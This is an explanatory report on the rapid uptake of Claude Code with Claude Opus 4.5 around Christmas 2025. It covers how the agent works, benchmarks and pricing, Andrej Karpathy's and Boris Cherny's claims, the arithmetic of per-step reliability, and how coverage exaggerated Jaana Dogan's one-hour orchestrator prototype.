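# Claude Code with Opus 4.5 over the December 2025 holidays: how it spread and what prominent engineers said

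## Claude Code, Opus 4.5 and the weeks around Christmas 2025

Claude Code is a program for writing software with the help of an AI model. It is made by Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude language models, and programmers mostly run it in the terminal, a text-only window for typing commands to a computer. On 24 November 2025 Anthropic released a new model to run inside it, Claude Opus 4.5, and many programmers spent the holidays a month later finding out what the two could do together. *Claude Is Taking the AI World by Storm* (Olson, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report from mid-January, described coders on a "Claude bender" and people with no programming training showing off their first piece of software. Many of these newcomers were vibe coding, which means describing the software you want to an AI and reading little or none of the code. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy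 coined the term in February 2025.

Accounts from that winter often conflate the model with the harness. Opus 4.5 is a model, which takes in text and produces text, so on its own it can suggest a fix to a program but can't open the file. Claude Code is a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, permissions and memory. Anthropic's glossary makes the same distinction. Together they form a coding agent, a program in which a language model reads and edits files, runs commands and tests, and repeats these steps until a task is done. Reports that "Claude Code got better" in late 2025 could reflect a change in either the model or the harness, and Anthropic updated both on the same day.

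### One session, step by step

Suppose the tests for a programmer's online shop start to fail. (A test is code that checks whether other code works, for instance whether the basket adds up correctly.) The programmer opens a terminal in the project's folder, types "claude", and then types "fix the failing tests". Claude Code now has access to the files in the folder, the record of past changes, and any command the programmer could run there. It also loads CLAUDE.md, a file containing the programmer's standing instructions for the project.

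Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses this request as its example. The model first requests a test run to find out which tests fail. The harness runs them and returns the error messages to the model as text. The model then searches for the relevant source files, reads them, edits them, and runs the tests again. If any still fail, the cycle repeats with the new error messages, sometimes through dozens of actions. The programmer can watch, interrupt with a correction, or leave the room. With an ordinary chatbot, the programmer would have to paste in the code, copy out the answer, run the tests, and paste back the errors.

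For a bigger job, the programmer can switch to plan mode, where Claude Code can read, search and run exploratory commands but can't edit the source files. It then presents a plan, and starts editing only after the programmer has corrected and approved it.

In its basic setting, outside plan mode, Claude Code asks before every file edit and every command. Users can let it edit files freely or approve certain commands in advance. At Christmas 2025, they had to approve actions themselves or turn the prompts off. Anthropic has since added an automatic mode, in which a second model screens most actions, and made it the usual starting point. Claude Code also takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so a bad edit is easy to reverse. The snapshots cover only files, so they can't undo a bad command to a live database.

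Long sessions can fill the context window, the model's working memory, which holds the conversation, the files it has read and the output of every command. When that happens, Claude Code replaces the older material with a summary, which can leave out instructions from early in the session. One reason to use subagents is to save space in the main session's window. A subagent has its own context window, takes on a single task, such as reading forty files to find the three that matter, and returns only a summary.

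Once the tests pass, the programmer can ask for a commit, a recorded set of changes to the code base. By default, Claude Code adds a line crediting Claude, called a co-author trailer, to the commit message. Outsiders can count Claude Code's commits by searching public code for that line, but they will miss commits by users who have turned it off. In a team, the next step is usually a pull request, a proposed set of changes that colleagues review and, if they accept it, merge into the code base. The code may then go into production, where users depend on it and somebody has to keep it tested, secure and working. A greenfield project, one that starts in an empty folder, avoids much of this work because there is no old code to understand and nothing that a change could break.

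Individual subscribers pay a flat monthly fee for Claude, with limits on how much they can use it in any five hours and in any week. A session that loops for an hour uses far more of that allowance than an hour of chat.

### How Cherny and the Claude Code team use it

Around New Year, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code and runs it at Anthropic, published tips for working with it. According to The Decoder's summary in *Google engineer says Claude Code built in one hour what her team...* (2026), Cherny's main advice was to give Claude a way to check its own work, which Cherny estimated doubles or triples the quality of the result.

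Checking helps because failing tests give the model something definite to work against. Without a test, a build or a screenshot to compare, the model has only its own judgement of whether the job is finished, and a plausible result can pass for a correct one. Anthropic's *Claude Code power user tips*, a later collection from Cherny's team, compares this to building a website without being allowed to open a browser. The collection still ranks checking above everything else, but it claims only a marked improvement, not a twofold or threefold one. That figure is best read as one expert user's impression.

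Cherny also starts most sessions in plan mode and goes back and forth with Claude until the plan is solid, after which Claude can usually finish in one pass. Some people on the team have one session write the plan and a second review it as a senior engineer. If the work goes wrong halfway, they return to planning instead of patching. When Claude makes a mistake, they add a rule against it to CLAUDE.md so later sessions start with the correction. Cherny's default model was Opus 4.5. The team argues that a large, slow model finishes the whole job sooner, even though each step takes longer, because it needs less steering and uses its tools better.

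Running several sessions at once was the habit that most surprised outsiders. The team recommends three to five, each in its own worktree (a separate copy of the project's files, so that the sessions don't overwrite each other), and calls this the biggest productivity gain. *Parallel sessions and subagents*, from Anthropic's training course, more cautiously suggests starting with two or three and sets the practical limit at the number of streams one person can properly review. Review became the bottleneck at Anthropic itself as its engineers produced more code, so the company built a team of reviewing agents to relieve it.

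All of this comes from the people who sell the product, but most of the advice is about catching errors, which an advertisement would not emphasize. The advice also suggests that someone who started with an empty folder and a one-sentence prompt on Boxing Day was using the tool quite differently from the people who built it.

### What Anthropic released on 24 November 2025

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* called the model "the best model in the world for coding, agents, and computer use". The main evidence came from two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix 500 real problems from software projects, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests work at the command line. TechInformed reported the model's scores from Anthropic's charts. Simon Willison, a developer with a closely followed blog about language models, had noted the rivals' scores a few days earlier in a post now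 listed under *15 posts tagged "november-2025-inflection"*.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 59.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI) | 77.9% | 58.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 76.2% | 54.2% |

The companies ran these tests in their own set-ups, so a gap of a point or two means little. Opus 4.5 had a thin lead over OpenAI's best coding model. Its lead over Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's cheaper model from earlier that autumn, was small on the first test and large on the second. Outside testing gave similar results. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reported that Opus 4.5 came first, with 44 percent, on a harder set of command-line tasks run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On the firm's general index, the same article placed it level with GPT-5.1 and behind Gemini 3 Pro.

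Anthropic also gave the model the take-home exam it uses for applicants to its performance engineering team. Within the two-hour limit, Opus 4.5 scored higher than any human candidate had. Anthropic noted in a footnote that this score came from a method that runs several attempts and selects among them. With no time limit, the model matched the best human candidate when working inside Claude Code. The exam measures technical skill under time pressure, and Anthropic acknowledged that it does not test collaboration, communication or the instincts that engineers develop over years.

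The price probably mattered as much as the scores. AI companies charge developers by the token, a chunk of text usually a little shorter than a word. *Claude 4*, Anthropic's May 2025 announcement of the previous Opus generation, listed a price of $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. Opus 4.5 cost a third as much, at $5 and $25. At a medium setting of "effort", a new control over how much the model works on a problem, it matched Sonnet 4.5's best SWE-bench score with 76% fewer output tokens. Sonnet charged $15 per million output tokens, so work that cost $15 in Sonnet's output cost about $6 in Opus's (240,000 tokens at $25 per million). At the highest effort, Opus beat Sonnet by 4.3 points in Anthropic's comparison with 48% fewer output tokens, which would cost about $13 for every $15 of Sonnet's output. These figures leave out the cost of input, which is considerable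 for an agent that keeps rereading files.

Anthropic removed the special caps on Opus and raised the overall limits on its Max and Team Premium plans, so these subscribers got roughly as many Opus tokens as they previously had for Sonnet. On the same day, Claude Code's plan mode began asking clarifying questions first and then writing the plan to a file that the user could edit. The desktop app could now run several sessions side by side.

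It was less obvious at first whether a working programmer would notice the new model. In *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, Willison (2025) described two days with a preview version, which did most of the work on 20 commits across 39 files of one of Willison's own projects. When the preview expired with the job unfinished, Willison went back to Sonnet 4.5 and carried on at the same pace. A year later, *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (Willison, 2026) called Opus 4.5 the first model whose default result in Claude Code was generally right. These accounts can both be true, since two days of work on a familiar project may be too short to reveal a drop in how often one has to step in. However, Willison made the earlier judgement with both models at hand and the later one with a year of hindsight.

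By December 2026, Anthropic had moved on from Opus 4.5 to models such as Opus 5.5, which was priced at $4 and $20 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that one tester used the model to migrate 680,000 lines of code in less than a day.

### Timeline

Accounts of this period often misdate GPT-5.2 to November 2025. On 4 January 2026 Willison described "GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 in November" as a turning point, and Axios' *Anthropic's "infinite vibe coding machine"* repeated the line three days later. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, as its *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) confirms. The company's November models belonged to the GPT-5.1 family, which Willison now names instead. Both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were available over Christmas.

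- 24 February 2025: Anthropic releases Claude Code as a limited research preview. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* describes a tool that can already edit code, run tests and commit the result.
- 22 May 2025: Claude Code becomes generally available, with extensions for popular code editors, at the launch event that Willison (2025), in *Live blog*, covered as it happened.
- 24 November 2025: Anthropic releases Opus 4.5.
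- 11 December 2025: OpenAI releases GPT-5.2.
- 25 to 31 December 2025: Anthropic doubles the usage limits of individual paying subscribers, under Anthropic's *Holiday 2025 Usage Promotion*.
- 26 December 2025: Karpathy posts about feeling behind as a programmer, the subject of *The guy who coined 'vibe coding' now says he's never felt more...*.
- About 3 January 2026: Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google, posts about a one-hour experiment with Claude Code. The Decoder reports it on 3 January and adds Dogan's clarification the next day.
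- 7 January 2026: Axios reports that Claude Code is "having a moment" among professionals and hobbyists.
- 12 January 2026: Anthropic releases Cowork, which offers the same kind of agent for office tasks without the terminal. Willison (2026), in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, reviews it that day. Access begins with Max subscribers on Apple computers and, according to Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026), extends to the cheaper Pro plan on 16 January. Cherny's team had built it in about ten days, using Claude Code.
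- 17 January 2026: The Wall Street Journal publishes Olson's report, which includes the holiday project of Malte Ubl, chief technology officer of the web-hosting company Vercel.

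## Andrej Karpathy's post and the view that coding agents crossed a threshold

On 26 December 2025, Andrej Karpathy wrote on X that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer", despite having helped found OpenAI and run AI at Tesla. By then he headed an education company, Eureka Labs. Weichart, in *Andrej Karpathy on the Evolving Programmer Landscape*, reproduces the post with its first replies and a count of 16 million views.

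Karpathy's post makes four claims, some much easier to check than others. The first is that he felt behind, which there is no reason to doubt. The second is that programmers themselves contribute less and less of the code. Anyone with access to a code base could try to count that, but he gave no figure until a month later. Third, he had "a sense" that he could be ten times more powerful if he properly combined what had become available over roughly the past year. This was a guess about potential, and he didn't say he had already become ten times faster. Finally, he said that failing to get the boost felt like a "skill issue", gaming slang that blames the player for losing.

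The remark about skill warrants caution because it makes the tenfold figure hard to disprove. Anyone who gets no gain can be told they are using the tools wrong. Karpathy, though, said only that it feels this way, and he was talking about himself.

One objection is that the post expresses unease about tools but measures nothing. That is correct, since it contains no task, no code and no before-and-after comparison. Even sympathetic readers questioned the framing. In *Back to the starting line*, Manrubia (2025) asked "Behind whom?" and argued that everyone had just gone back to the start together. Manrubia, a programmer at the software company 37signals, had used Claude Code for much of the year, supervising it closely, and also felt he was getting only a fraction of what it could do. Karpathy wasn't alone in the feeling, but a hunch shared by two people doesn't show how much untapped potential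 there is.

Others thought the urgency was misplaced. Code with Andrea (2026), a newsletter for app developers, shared a video response from the programming teacher Maximilian Schwarzmüller whose message was "Relax". A commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News argued that one could wait a couple of years, see which methods worked best, and learn only those.

### The layer with no manual

Karpathy said he felt behind because programmers now had a new layer to master on top of the old ones, and he listed about sixteen parts of it. Agents, subagents, contexts, memory, modes and permissions all appeared in the Claude Code session above. Prompts are the user's requests, and workflows are routines that combine the parts. The rest are explained briefly below.

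| Term | What it is |
|---|---|
| Tools | Actions the model can ask the harness to carry out, such as reading a file or searching the web |
| Slash commands | Shortcuts, including saved instructions, that the user runs by typing a slash and a short name |
| Skills | Instructions for one kind of job, which the model loads only when that job comes up |
| Hooks | Commands that the harness runs automatically at set moments, for instance to tidy the code after every edit |
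| MCP (Model Context Protocol) | A standard way to connect a model to outside services, such as a database or a calendar |
| LSP (Language Server Protocol) | A standard way for an editor or agent to look up where code is defined and which lines contain errors |
| Plugins | Packages that install several of these extras at once |
| IDE integrations | Links to the IDE (integrated development environment), the editor in which many programmers work |

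Each part is easy to understand on its own, but the combination is difficult because the parts behave differently. A hook is ordinary software and does the same thing every time, while a standing instruction is text that the model reads but may not follow. Suppose the owner of the online shop wants Claude Code to leave the payment code alone. A sentence in CLAUDE.md saying so will usually work. A hook that rejects edits to the payment folder will block every edit the model tries to make in the normal way, although the model might still change the files through some other command. Knowing which rules to write down and which to enforce takes skill, and in December 2025 people were mostly learning it by trial and error. Karpathy complained that all this machinery surrounds models that are fallible, hard to interpret and constantly changing.

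### What Karpathy said about Opus 4.5

The post doesn't name a product. It mentions hooks, skills, subagents and slash commands, which were all Claude Code features at the time, but rival harnesses had some of them too. It also describes a year of new tools, which covers far more than Opus 4.5, released one month earlier.

Boris Cherny replied to Karpathy's post that he felt the same way most weeks. He said he sometimes started on a problem by hand and then had to remind himself that Claude could probably do it. Karpathy answered that he had similar experiences. He said the tool fires pellets and sometimes misfires, but "once in a while", when you hold it just right, a laser beam melts your problem. The description implies that he found the tool unreliable. In another comment that week, he called Opus 4.5 very good and said that people who hadn't kept up over the previous 30 days already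 had an outdated view.

Around the same time, Karpathy tried using Claude Code to control the lights in his home. It found the lighting controllers on his wifi network, looked up the manual online, told him which button to press to pair with them, and switched the kitchen lights on and off to check the connection. He then started vibe coding a replacement for the manufacturer's app.

### The sceptic of October 2025

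Two months earlier, Karpathy had said of AI agents that "they just don't work". He later changed his mind, but less than The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"...* suggested when it contrasted that remark with his later enthusiasm and called the change a dramatic reversal.

The line comes from an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who published the transcript as *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Karpathy was describing an agent as a kind of employee or intern who remembers what you said last week and can use a computer as a person does. He thought such an agent was about a decade away. He also said that he used Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, every day and found them extremely impressive. Willison (2026) pointed out at the time that replacements for human employees weren't arriving in 2025, but coding agents that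 run tools in a loop were already here.

Karpathy was more precise about coding itself, and still unimpressed. He had just spent a little over a month writing nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that show every stage of building a small ChatGPT. He found agents good at boilerplate, the routine code that appears all over the internet, but "not net useful" on the core of nanochat. For example, the program trains on eight processors that must keep combining their results. Karpathy had written his own routine for this, and the models kept suggesting the standard component that most people use. They also padded the code with needless error handling and called outdated functions. His "sweet spot" was autocomplete, where the programmer types the first few letters and the model finishes the line.

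He did hand over some of the writing for a report, where mistakes didn't matter much, and for a rewrite of one component in Rust, a programming language he was fairly new to. He was comfortable with the rewrite because he already had tests and a Python version that he fully understood. So in October he already trusted agents when he had an independent way to check their work.

Karpathy blamed the models when agents disappointed him in October, but in his December post he suspected that he was getting too little from them and blamed himself. Both judgements could be fair if the models had improved in between, as he later argued.

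### From a feeling to a threshold

Karpathy made the threshold claim in a second long post, on 26 January 2026; his December post doesn't mention it. *Karpathy's Claude Code Field Notes* (Guo, 2026) quotes the January post at length. Karpathy wrote that in November about 80% of his coding was manual work with autocomplete and 20% was agents, and that by December the split was 80% agents and 20% edits and touch-ups. According to The Decoder, he called this the biggest change to how he works in about two decades, and thought that agents, "Claude and Codex" especially, had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" around December.

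The same post lists many faults in the agents. Karpathy wrote that they made conceptual mistakes like those of a hasty junior developer, such as making a wrong assumption and building on it without checking, instead of the simple syntax errors they used to make. They wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do, then cut them down as soon as he objected. He advised anyone with code they cared about to "watch them like a hawk".

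The tenfold figure also remained uncertain. According to erdscribe's *Karpathy on Claude Code*, a close paraphrase of the post, Karpathy said it wasn't clear how to measure the speed-up. He felt much faster, but thought the main effect was that he did more, including things that hadn't been worth coding before. The 80/20 split also describes one person's mix of projects. *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding*, in the addyo newsletter, suggested that it may fit greenfield or personal projects better than old code bases. The split is also a rough estimate of how he did his coding, so it doesn't measure how much more coding he did.

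In February 2026 Karpathy made the point more strongly, writing that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Willison (2026) quoted the post on the 26th. Karpathy began the sentence by noting "a number of asterisks", a qualification that is easy to leave out when repeating the claim.

His example, reproduced in gu-log's *Programming is Becoming Unrecognizable* (2026), was a dashboard for his home security cameras. In one long sentence, he told an agent to log in to a small AI computer, set up secure access, install the software for running models, download and time a model that understands video, build a web page to show the results, test everything, make it start automatically, and write a report. The agent ran for about 30 minutes, hit several problems and looked up solutions. The task was long, but its parts are standard and well documented, and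 a failure at most stages is easy to see. That makes it closer to the work he already thought agents were good at in October than to the core of nanochat.

By March, Karpathy had built autoresearch, in which a coding agent runs hundreds of experiments with little supervision to find better ways to train nanochat. That month, Tobias Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, tried a variant on Liquid, Shopify software that hundreds of people had been refining for 20 years. Willison reported that after around 120 experiments, Liquid processed pages 53% faster on its benchmarks. The project had 974 tests to catch any change that broke something. This result is much better evidence than a feeling, though the task had an unusually clear score to improve.

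Karpathy revisited the December change at a conference that Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026) dates to 20 April. According to the transcript in his *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (2026), he recalled that he was on a break and had more time, that the chunks of code "just came out fine", and that he couldn't remember when he had last corrected one. This account is more positive than both his January list of faults and other parts of the same talk. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, quotes him as saying that the code sometimes gives him "a little bit of a heart attack" because it is bloated, full of copy-and-paste and "really gross", even though it works.

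One of his examples was a bug in MenuGen, his app for illustrating restaurant menus. The agent had matched people's payments to their accounts by email address, which fails for anyone who pays with one address and logs in with another. The program runs and passes a simple test, so you have to know how customers behave to see the problem. In the same talk he said that people who are very good with these tools gain far more than the proverbial tenfold, but he again gave no measurement.

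On 19 May 2026, Karpathy announced that he was joining Anthropic. According to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026), he would start a team that uses Claude to speed up research on pretraining, the stage that gives a model its core knowledge. None of the statements above came from an Anthropic employee, but Karpathy's later ones did. In June 2026, after the release of Claude Fable 5, he wrote that working software "increasingly comes out on a tap" and that he wanted more and more of it.

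### Cherny's thirty days

Karpathy's post gave no such figures, but Cherny did in a statement that Willison (2025) quoted on 27 December. Cherny reported landing 259 pull requests in the previous thirty days, with 497 commits, 40,000 lines added and 38,000 removed. He said Claude Code and Opus 4.5 had written every line.

That works out at almost nine pull requests a day, weekends included, each adding about 150 lines and removing nearly as many. The last sentence is the most informative, because it means that the lead developer of a widely used product had apparently gone a month without writing any of its code by hand, while the product kept shipping. A sceptic could no longer reasonably say that agents were only for demos and side projects, but could still argue that they couldn't do the same for developers other than Boris Cherny.

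They might well be right. Cherny built the harness and knows how it behaves better than almost anyone, and he was working on a code base that his team had arranged to suit it. The thirty days began around 27 November, three days after the release of Opus 4.5, and he gave no figure for an earlier month, so there is no way to tell from them how much the new model added.

The line counts are even weaker evidence. Cherny added 40,000 lines and removed 38,000, so the code base grew by only 2,000. Those figures could come from a month of replacing clumsy old code with better code, or from an agent repeatedly rewriting its own mistakes. Moving a file can count as hundreds of lines added and hundreds removed. The number of pull requests depends partly on how finely a programmer divides the work. Cherny's statement doesn't include how many of the changes caused bugs, or how many hours he spent planning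 and reviewing. "Written by Claude Code" refers to the text of the program, and Cherny was still deciding what the program should do.

### Why a small gain in reliability can matter so much

On the main coding benchmark, Opus 4.5 beat the cheaper Sonnet 4.5 by less than four points. Anyone who holds the threshold view has to explain how such a small gain could turn agents that "basically didn't work" into agents that do.

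A small improvement in a model's reliability at each step can make it much more likely to finish a long task. Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that a task takes 20 steps and a single bad step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes the task with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%. At 99% per step, the probability more than doubles to 0.99²⁰, or 82%.

Someone who hands over three steps at a time would see a much smaller improvement. Their success rate would rise from 86% to 97%, which is easy to miss over a couple of days. This may be part of why Willison, who tried Opus 4.5 before its release, couldn't tell at first that it had changed much.

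The calculation assumes that a failure on one step doesn't change the chance of failure on the others, but real failures cluster. Suppose half of all tasks are familiar, with 99% success per step, and half are unfamiliar, with 91%. The average per step is still 95%, but the average chance of finishing a 20-step task rises to 48%, because the failures are concentrated in the unfamiliar tasks. With the same model, a user with mostly familiar work would say that agents are excellent, while someone writing nanochat would say they are useless.

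A coding agent can also catch its own mistakes, so the assumption that one bad step is fatal is too pessimistic. If the agent notices and repairs four out of five mistakes, a 5% failure rate per step becomes 1%, and a 1% rate becomes 0.2%.

| Success per step | 20 steps, no repair | 20 steps, four in five errors repaired | 100 steps, no repair | 100 steps, four in five errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
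| 95% | 36% | 82% | 0.6% | 37% |
| 99% | 82% | 96% | 37% | 82% |

Self-correction shifts the threshold to longer tasks. If the agent repairs four in five errors, switching to the better model raises success on the 20-step task only from 82% to 96%, and the large jump comes on the 100-step task instead. With that repair rate, a 95% model does exactly as well as a 99% model that repairs none, so a user who finds that long jobs have started to work can't tell whether the model makes fewer mistakes or the agent catches more of them. An agent can only repair errors it notices, so it would catch a failing test but miss the MenuGen payment bug.

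Karpathy had made a related argument in October but drew the opposite conclusion. He told Patel that reliability is a "march of nines", in which going from 99% to 99.9% takes as much work as going from 90% to 99%. He thought his team at Tesla had got through two or three nines in his five years working on self-driving cars. He concluded that demos are easy to build but products take a long time, and said this also applied to production software, where a mistake can leak millions of people's personal data.

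But if each nine takes the same effort, steady effort makes the longest manageable task about ten times longer each time. By the same simple calculation, which assumes errors are not repaired, a model that is right 90% of the time per step has even odds of finishing a task of about 7 steps. At 99% the figure is about 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is about 690. This is compatible with Karpathy's October caution, since a hobby dashboard needs far fewer nines than a payment system.

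The time delegation saves or wastes is another reason to expect a sudden change in programmers' behaviour. Suppose a job takes an hour by hand. Giving it to an agent takes 15 minutes of describing and reviewing, and if the agent fails, you lose another 30 minutes working out why and then do the job by hand anyway. At a 36% success rate, delegating takes 73 minutes on average, which is longer than doing the job yourself. At 82% it takes 31 minutes, so it makes sense to delegate every job of this kind. The break-even point is 50%. A sensible programmer could therefore switch from working mostly by hand to mostly using agents within weeks, even if the models improved smoothly, as long as the improvement took them past 50%.

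I think this shows that modest benchmark gains don't rule out a real threshold, but it doesn't show that coding agents crossed one in late 2025.

 

### The "November inflection"

The evidence that coding agents crossed a threshold comes largely from experienced users. Willison (2026) gave the idea its best-known wording on 4 January 2026, when he wrote that models sometimes get incrementally better in a way that "tips across an invisible capability line", after which many harder coding problems open up. The jump he described was in what people could do with the models.

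In May, Willison (2026) also suggested a cause in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*. He said OpenAI and Anthropic had spent most of 2025 training models on problems that a computer can mark automatically, reinforcing whatever led to correct answers. Code suits this training well because a program can run the tests. By November, he said, coding agents had gone "from often-work to mostly-work". He gave much the same account at a conference in September, in *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (Willison, 2026).

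Willison's retrospective of 24 November 2026 describes something close to the break-even point. Before Opus 4.5, he hadn't used Claude Code every day because he had to correct it so often that it didn't clearly save time. Afterwards, using it was faster than working through most everyday problems himself. He adds that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models did the same for Codex that month. If so, the improvement was common to the leading coding agents, and both Claude Code and Codex crossed the threshold.

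Martin Fowler, a veteran writer on software design, gave Anthropic more of the credit. In *November Inflection*, Fowler (2026) called Opus 4.5 inside Claude Code a key moment, though he also repeated the mistake of placing GPT-5.2 in November. Programmers respect Fowler, but his note is short and supports the claim with only two quotations. One is Willison's sentence about the invisible line, so Fowler and Willison shouldn't count as independent sources. The other is from Adam Tornhill, a programmer of almost four decades, who wrote his last lines of code by hand in late 2025 and only later realized they were the last.

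Fowler also observed that the Christmas break reinforced the change by giving busy people a couple of weeks to play. Willison, who was one of them, says he got over-excited and started several wildly ambitious projects, including a version of JavaScript written in Python. He concluded in May that nobody needed a "buggy, slow, insecure half-baked" one, and he has quietly retired quite a few of the other projects.

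By November 2026, Willison had counted three inflection points in twelve months. The second came in June and July with Claude Fable 5 and its peers, which could often solve a problem by brute force once they had a goal and the right tools. This partly supports the Hacker News commenter who preferred to wait, since a user of those models could skip some of the items on Karpathy's list. The third came in September and October, when models became good at 3D modelling and making games.

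A charitable explanation for three thresholds in a year, consistent with the arithmetic, is that steadily improving models pass the break-even point for one kind of work after another. The word could also be overused. In *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, a Hacker News discussion of Willison's May talk, a commenter wondered how much of the inflection was marketing, because the latest OpenAI models still struggled to build a game. Willison had similar trouble as late as August, when one model's game played badly and another's was dull after 90 seconds. In October he told Opus 5.5 to make a strategy game a lot more fun. It spent 12 hours playtesting and rebalancing, and by his account the game was deeply entertaining the next day.

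## Jaana Dogan's one-hour prototype and the view that the hard part was knowing what to build

Jaana Dogan was a principal engineer at Google working on the Gemini API, through which outside developers use Google's language models. On the night of 2 to 3 January 2026, a week after Karpathy's post, she wrote on X that Google had been trying to build "distributed agent orchestrators" since the previous year, and that there were various options and not everyone agreed. She said she had then given Claude Code a description of the problem, and it "generated what we built last year in an hour".

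She added that the result wasn't perfect and that she was still working on it. In a reply quoted by Willison (2026), she said the prompt was three paragraphs long and contained no real details, because she couldn't share anything proprietary. She had built what she called a "toy version" from existing ideas to see what Claude Code could do. A toy version is a working but simplified system not fit for production.

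PPC Land, a marketing news site that collected her replies, dates that answer to 3 January, so the most important qualification was public within about a day. Far more people saw the original post, which had 5.4 million views within hours, according to PPC Land. Platformer's *The project that turned me into a Claude Code believer* later put the number of views at more than 8 million.

### What a distributed agent orchestrator does

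An orchestrator is software that starts AI agents, passes work between them, tracks their progress and handles failures. "Distributed" means the agents run on several machines, any of which can crash or lose contact while the others keep running.

Suppose the online shop has to recall a faulty kettle. One agent finds the 200 customers who bought it, a second refunds them one by one, a third arranges replacements, and a member of staff approves the larger refunds. Halfway through, the machine running the refund agent crashes. If a new agent starts from the top of the list, it will refund some customers twice. The orchestrator therefore keeps an event log, a permanent record of each completed step, so the new agent can continue after the last entry.

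This works unless the crash comes between sending a refund and logging it. If the 120th refund has gone out but the log ends at 119, customer 120 gets a second refund. If the agent writes the entry before sending the money, customer 120 may get nothing. The usual fix is to give every refund a unique number so that the payment company can reject a repeat, but every outside service the agents use has to support this.

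Shared records cause a different problem. Suppose two agents both read that the shop has 10 spare kettles. One sends out three and records that 7 are left, the other sends out two and records 8, and the true number is 5. A single controller that makes all the changes one at a time prevents this, but every agent then has to wait for it, and somebody has to plan for what happens if it fails.

*Introducing Agent Executor, Google's distributed Agent Runtime* (Dogan and Bao, 2026) describes a system with this kind of event log and single writer. The system also runs agents in sandboxes, sealed-off environments that limit the damage a bad command can do, and lets users who lose their connection catch up on what they missed. Scion, another experimental Google system from spring 2026, gives each agent its own identity and credentials (InfoQ, *Google Open Sources Experimental Multi-Agent Orchestration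 Testbed Scion*, 2026).

Engineers have known most of these techniques for decades. The hard part is choosing among them, because each has drawbacks and the right balance depends on the job. Someone answering customer questions wants speed and can tolerate an occasional lost message, while someone issuing refunds would rather wait another second than pay twice. People at a company that wants a single orchestrator for both jobs can therefore disagree about how it should work.

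### The clarification of 4 January

Dogan posted a longer explanation on 4 January, which The Decoder added to the top of its article. Google had built several versions of the system in the previous year, but they involved trade-offs and no clear winner had emerged. She wrote that coding agents prompted with the best surviving ideas could produce a decent toy version in about an hour. Hers wasn't production grade, but it was a useful starting point.

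She also said the quality had surprised her, because she hadn't prompted in depth about design choices and Claude Code had still given her some good recommendations. People who treated her clarification as a retreat tended to skip this. In a reply that PPC Land quotes, she said that the previous 12 months had been about validating different options and that by the end she knew the ideal architecture, but the agent "was able to come up with it without instructions".

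Google allowed its engineers to use Claude Code only for open-source projects, which is one reason it made sense for Dogan to leave company details out of her test. When someone asked when Gemini would reach this level, she answered that Google was working hard on "the models and the harness". She told someone else that the goal was to beat the competition and that Anthropic had done a great job on its harness. Dogan worked for a direct competitor and had little commercial reason to flatter Claude Code, so her praise is more credible than Cherny's, though she could still have sincerely misjudged a one-hour test.

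Dogan had also underestimated this technology before. By her account, AI systems could complete single lines of code in 2022, complete whole sections in 2023, work across several files in 2024, and create or restructure whole code bases in 2025. In 2022 she didn't believe that AI working across several files could become a practical product for developers worldwide, and in 2023 she thought AI that could create or restructure whole code bases was five years away.

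### How a year's system became a year's labour

Dogan wrote that Claude Code had generated "what we built last year", which doesn't say how long the work took. Later accounts gave a duration. The Decoder wrote that her team had "spent a year on" it, and Storyboard18 titled its article *One year of Google’s work done in an hour by Claude Code* (2026). Rahul M (2026), in *'This Isn't Funny'*, said it took more than a year. The commentary *Claude Codes* shortened the story to "built in an hour what took a Google team a year", but printed the original post underneath.

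SlashGear's *Google Programmer Claims AI Solved A Problem That Took Human Coders A Year* started from a second-hand account by the AI engineer Rohan Paul, who wrote that Claude Code had "matched 1 year of team output in 1 hour". SlashGear also reported that Dogan stressed the tool had found nothing new and had only replicated her team's work, which is hard to reconcile with what she said about its design recommendations. Dogan was writing in the first days of January 2026, so "last year" meant 2025, not 2024 as Storyboard18 and PPC Land reported.

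A commenter on Hacker News used rough arithmetic to show that Claude Code can't have done a team's year of work in an hour. Claude Code might write 1,000 to 3,000 lines of good code in an hour. Spread over 250 working days, that is 4 to 12 lines a day for a whole team of Google engineers. Either the team spent most of its year on something other than writing code, or the prototype was far smaller than what the team had built, and Dogan's clarification supports both explanations.

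The missing work includes trying designs that are later rejected, getting other teams to agree, connecting the system to everything around it, and making it withstand failures, attacks and heavy use. Paul Graham, co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that AI "cuts through bureaucracy" because it will generate a version 1 while a big organization dithers. But Google already had several versions and hadn't agreed on which to keep. Another prototype wouldn't settle that unless everyone had agreed in advance to accept Claude's version.

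Dogan complained that week that the industry had so much red tape it was a miracle it wasn't grinding to a halt. Her original post is at least partly a complaint about how slowly large companies make decisions, but most of the coverage presented it as a measurement of Claude Code.

### What faster coding does to a whole project

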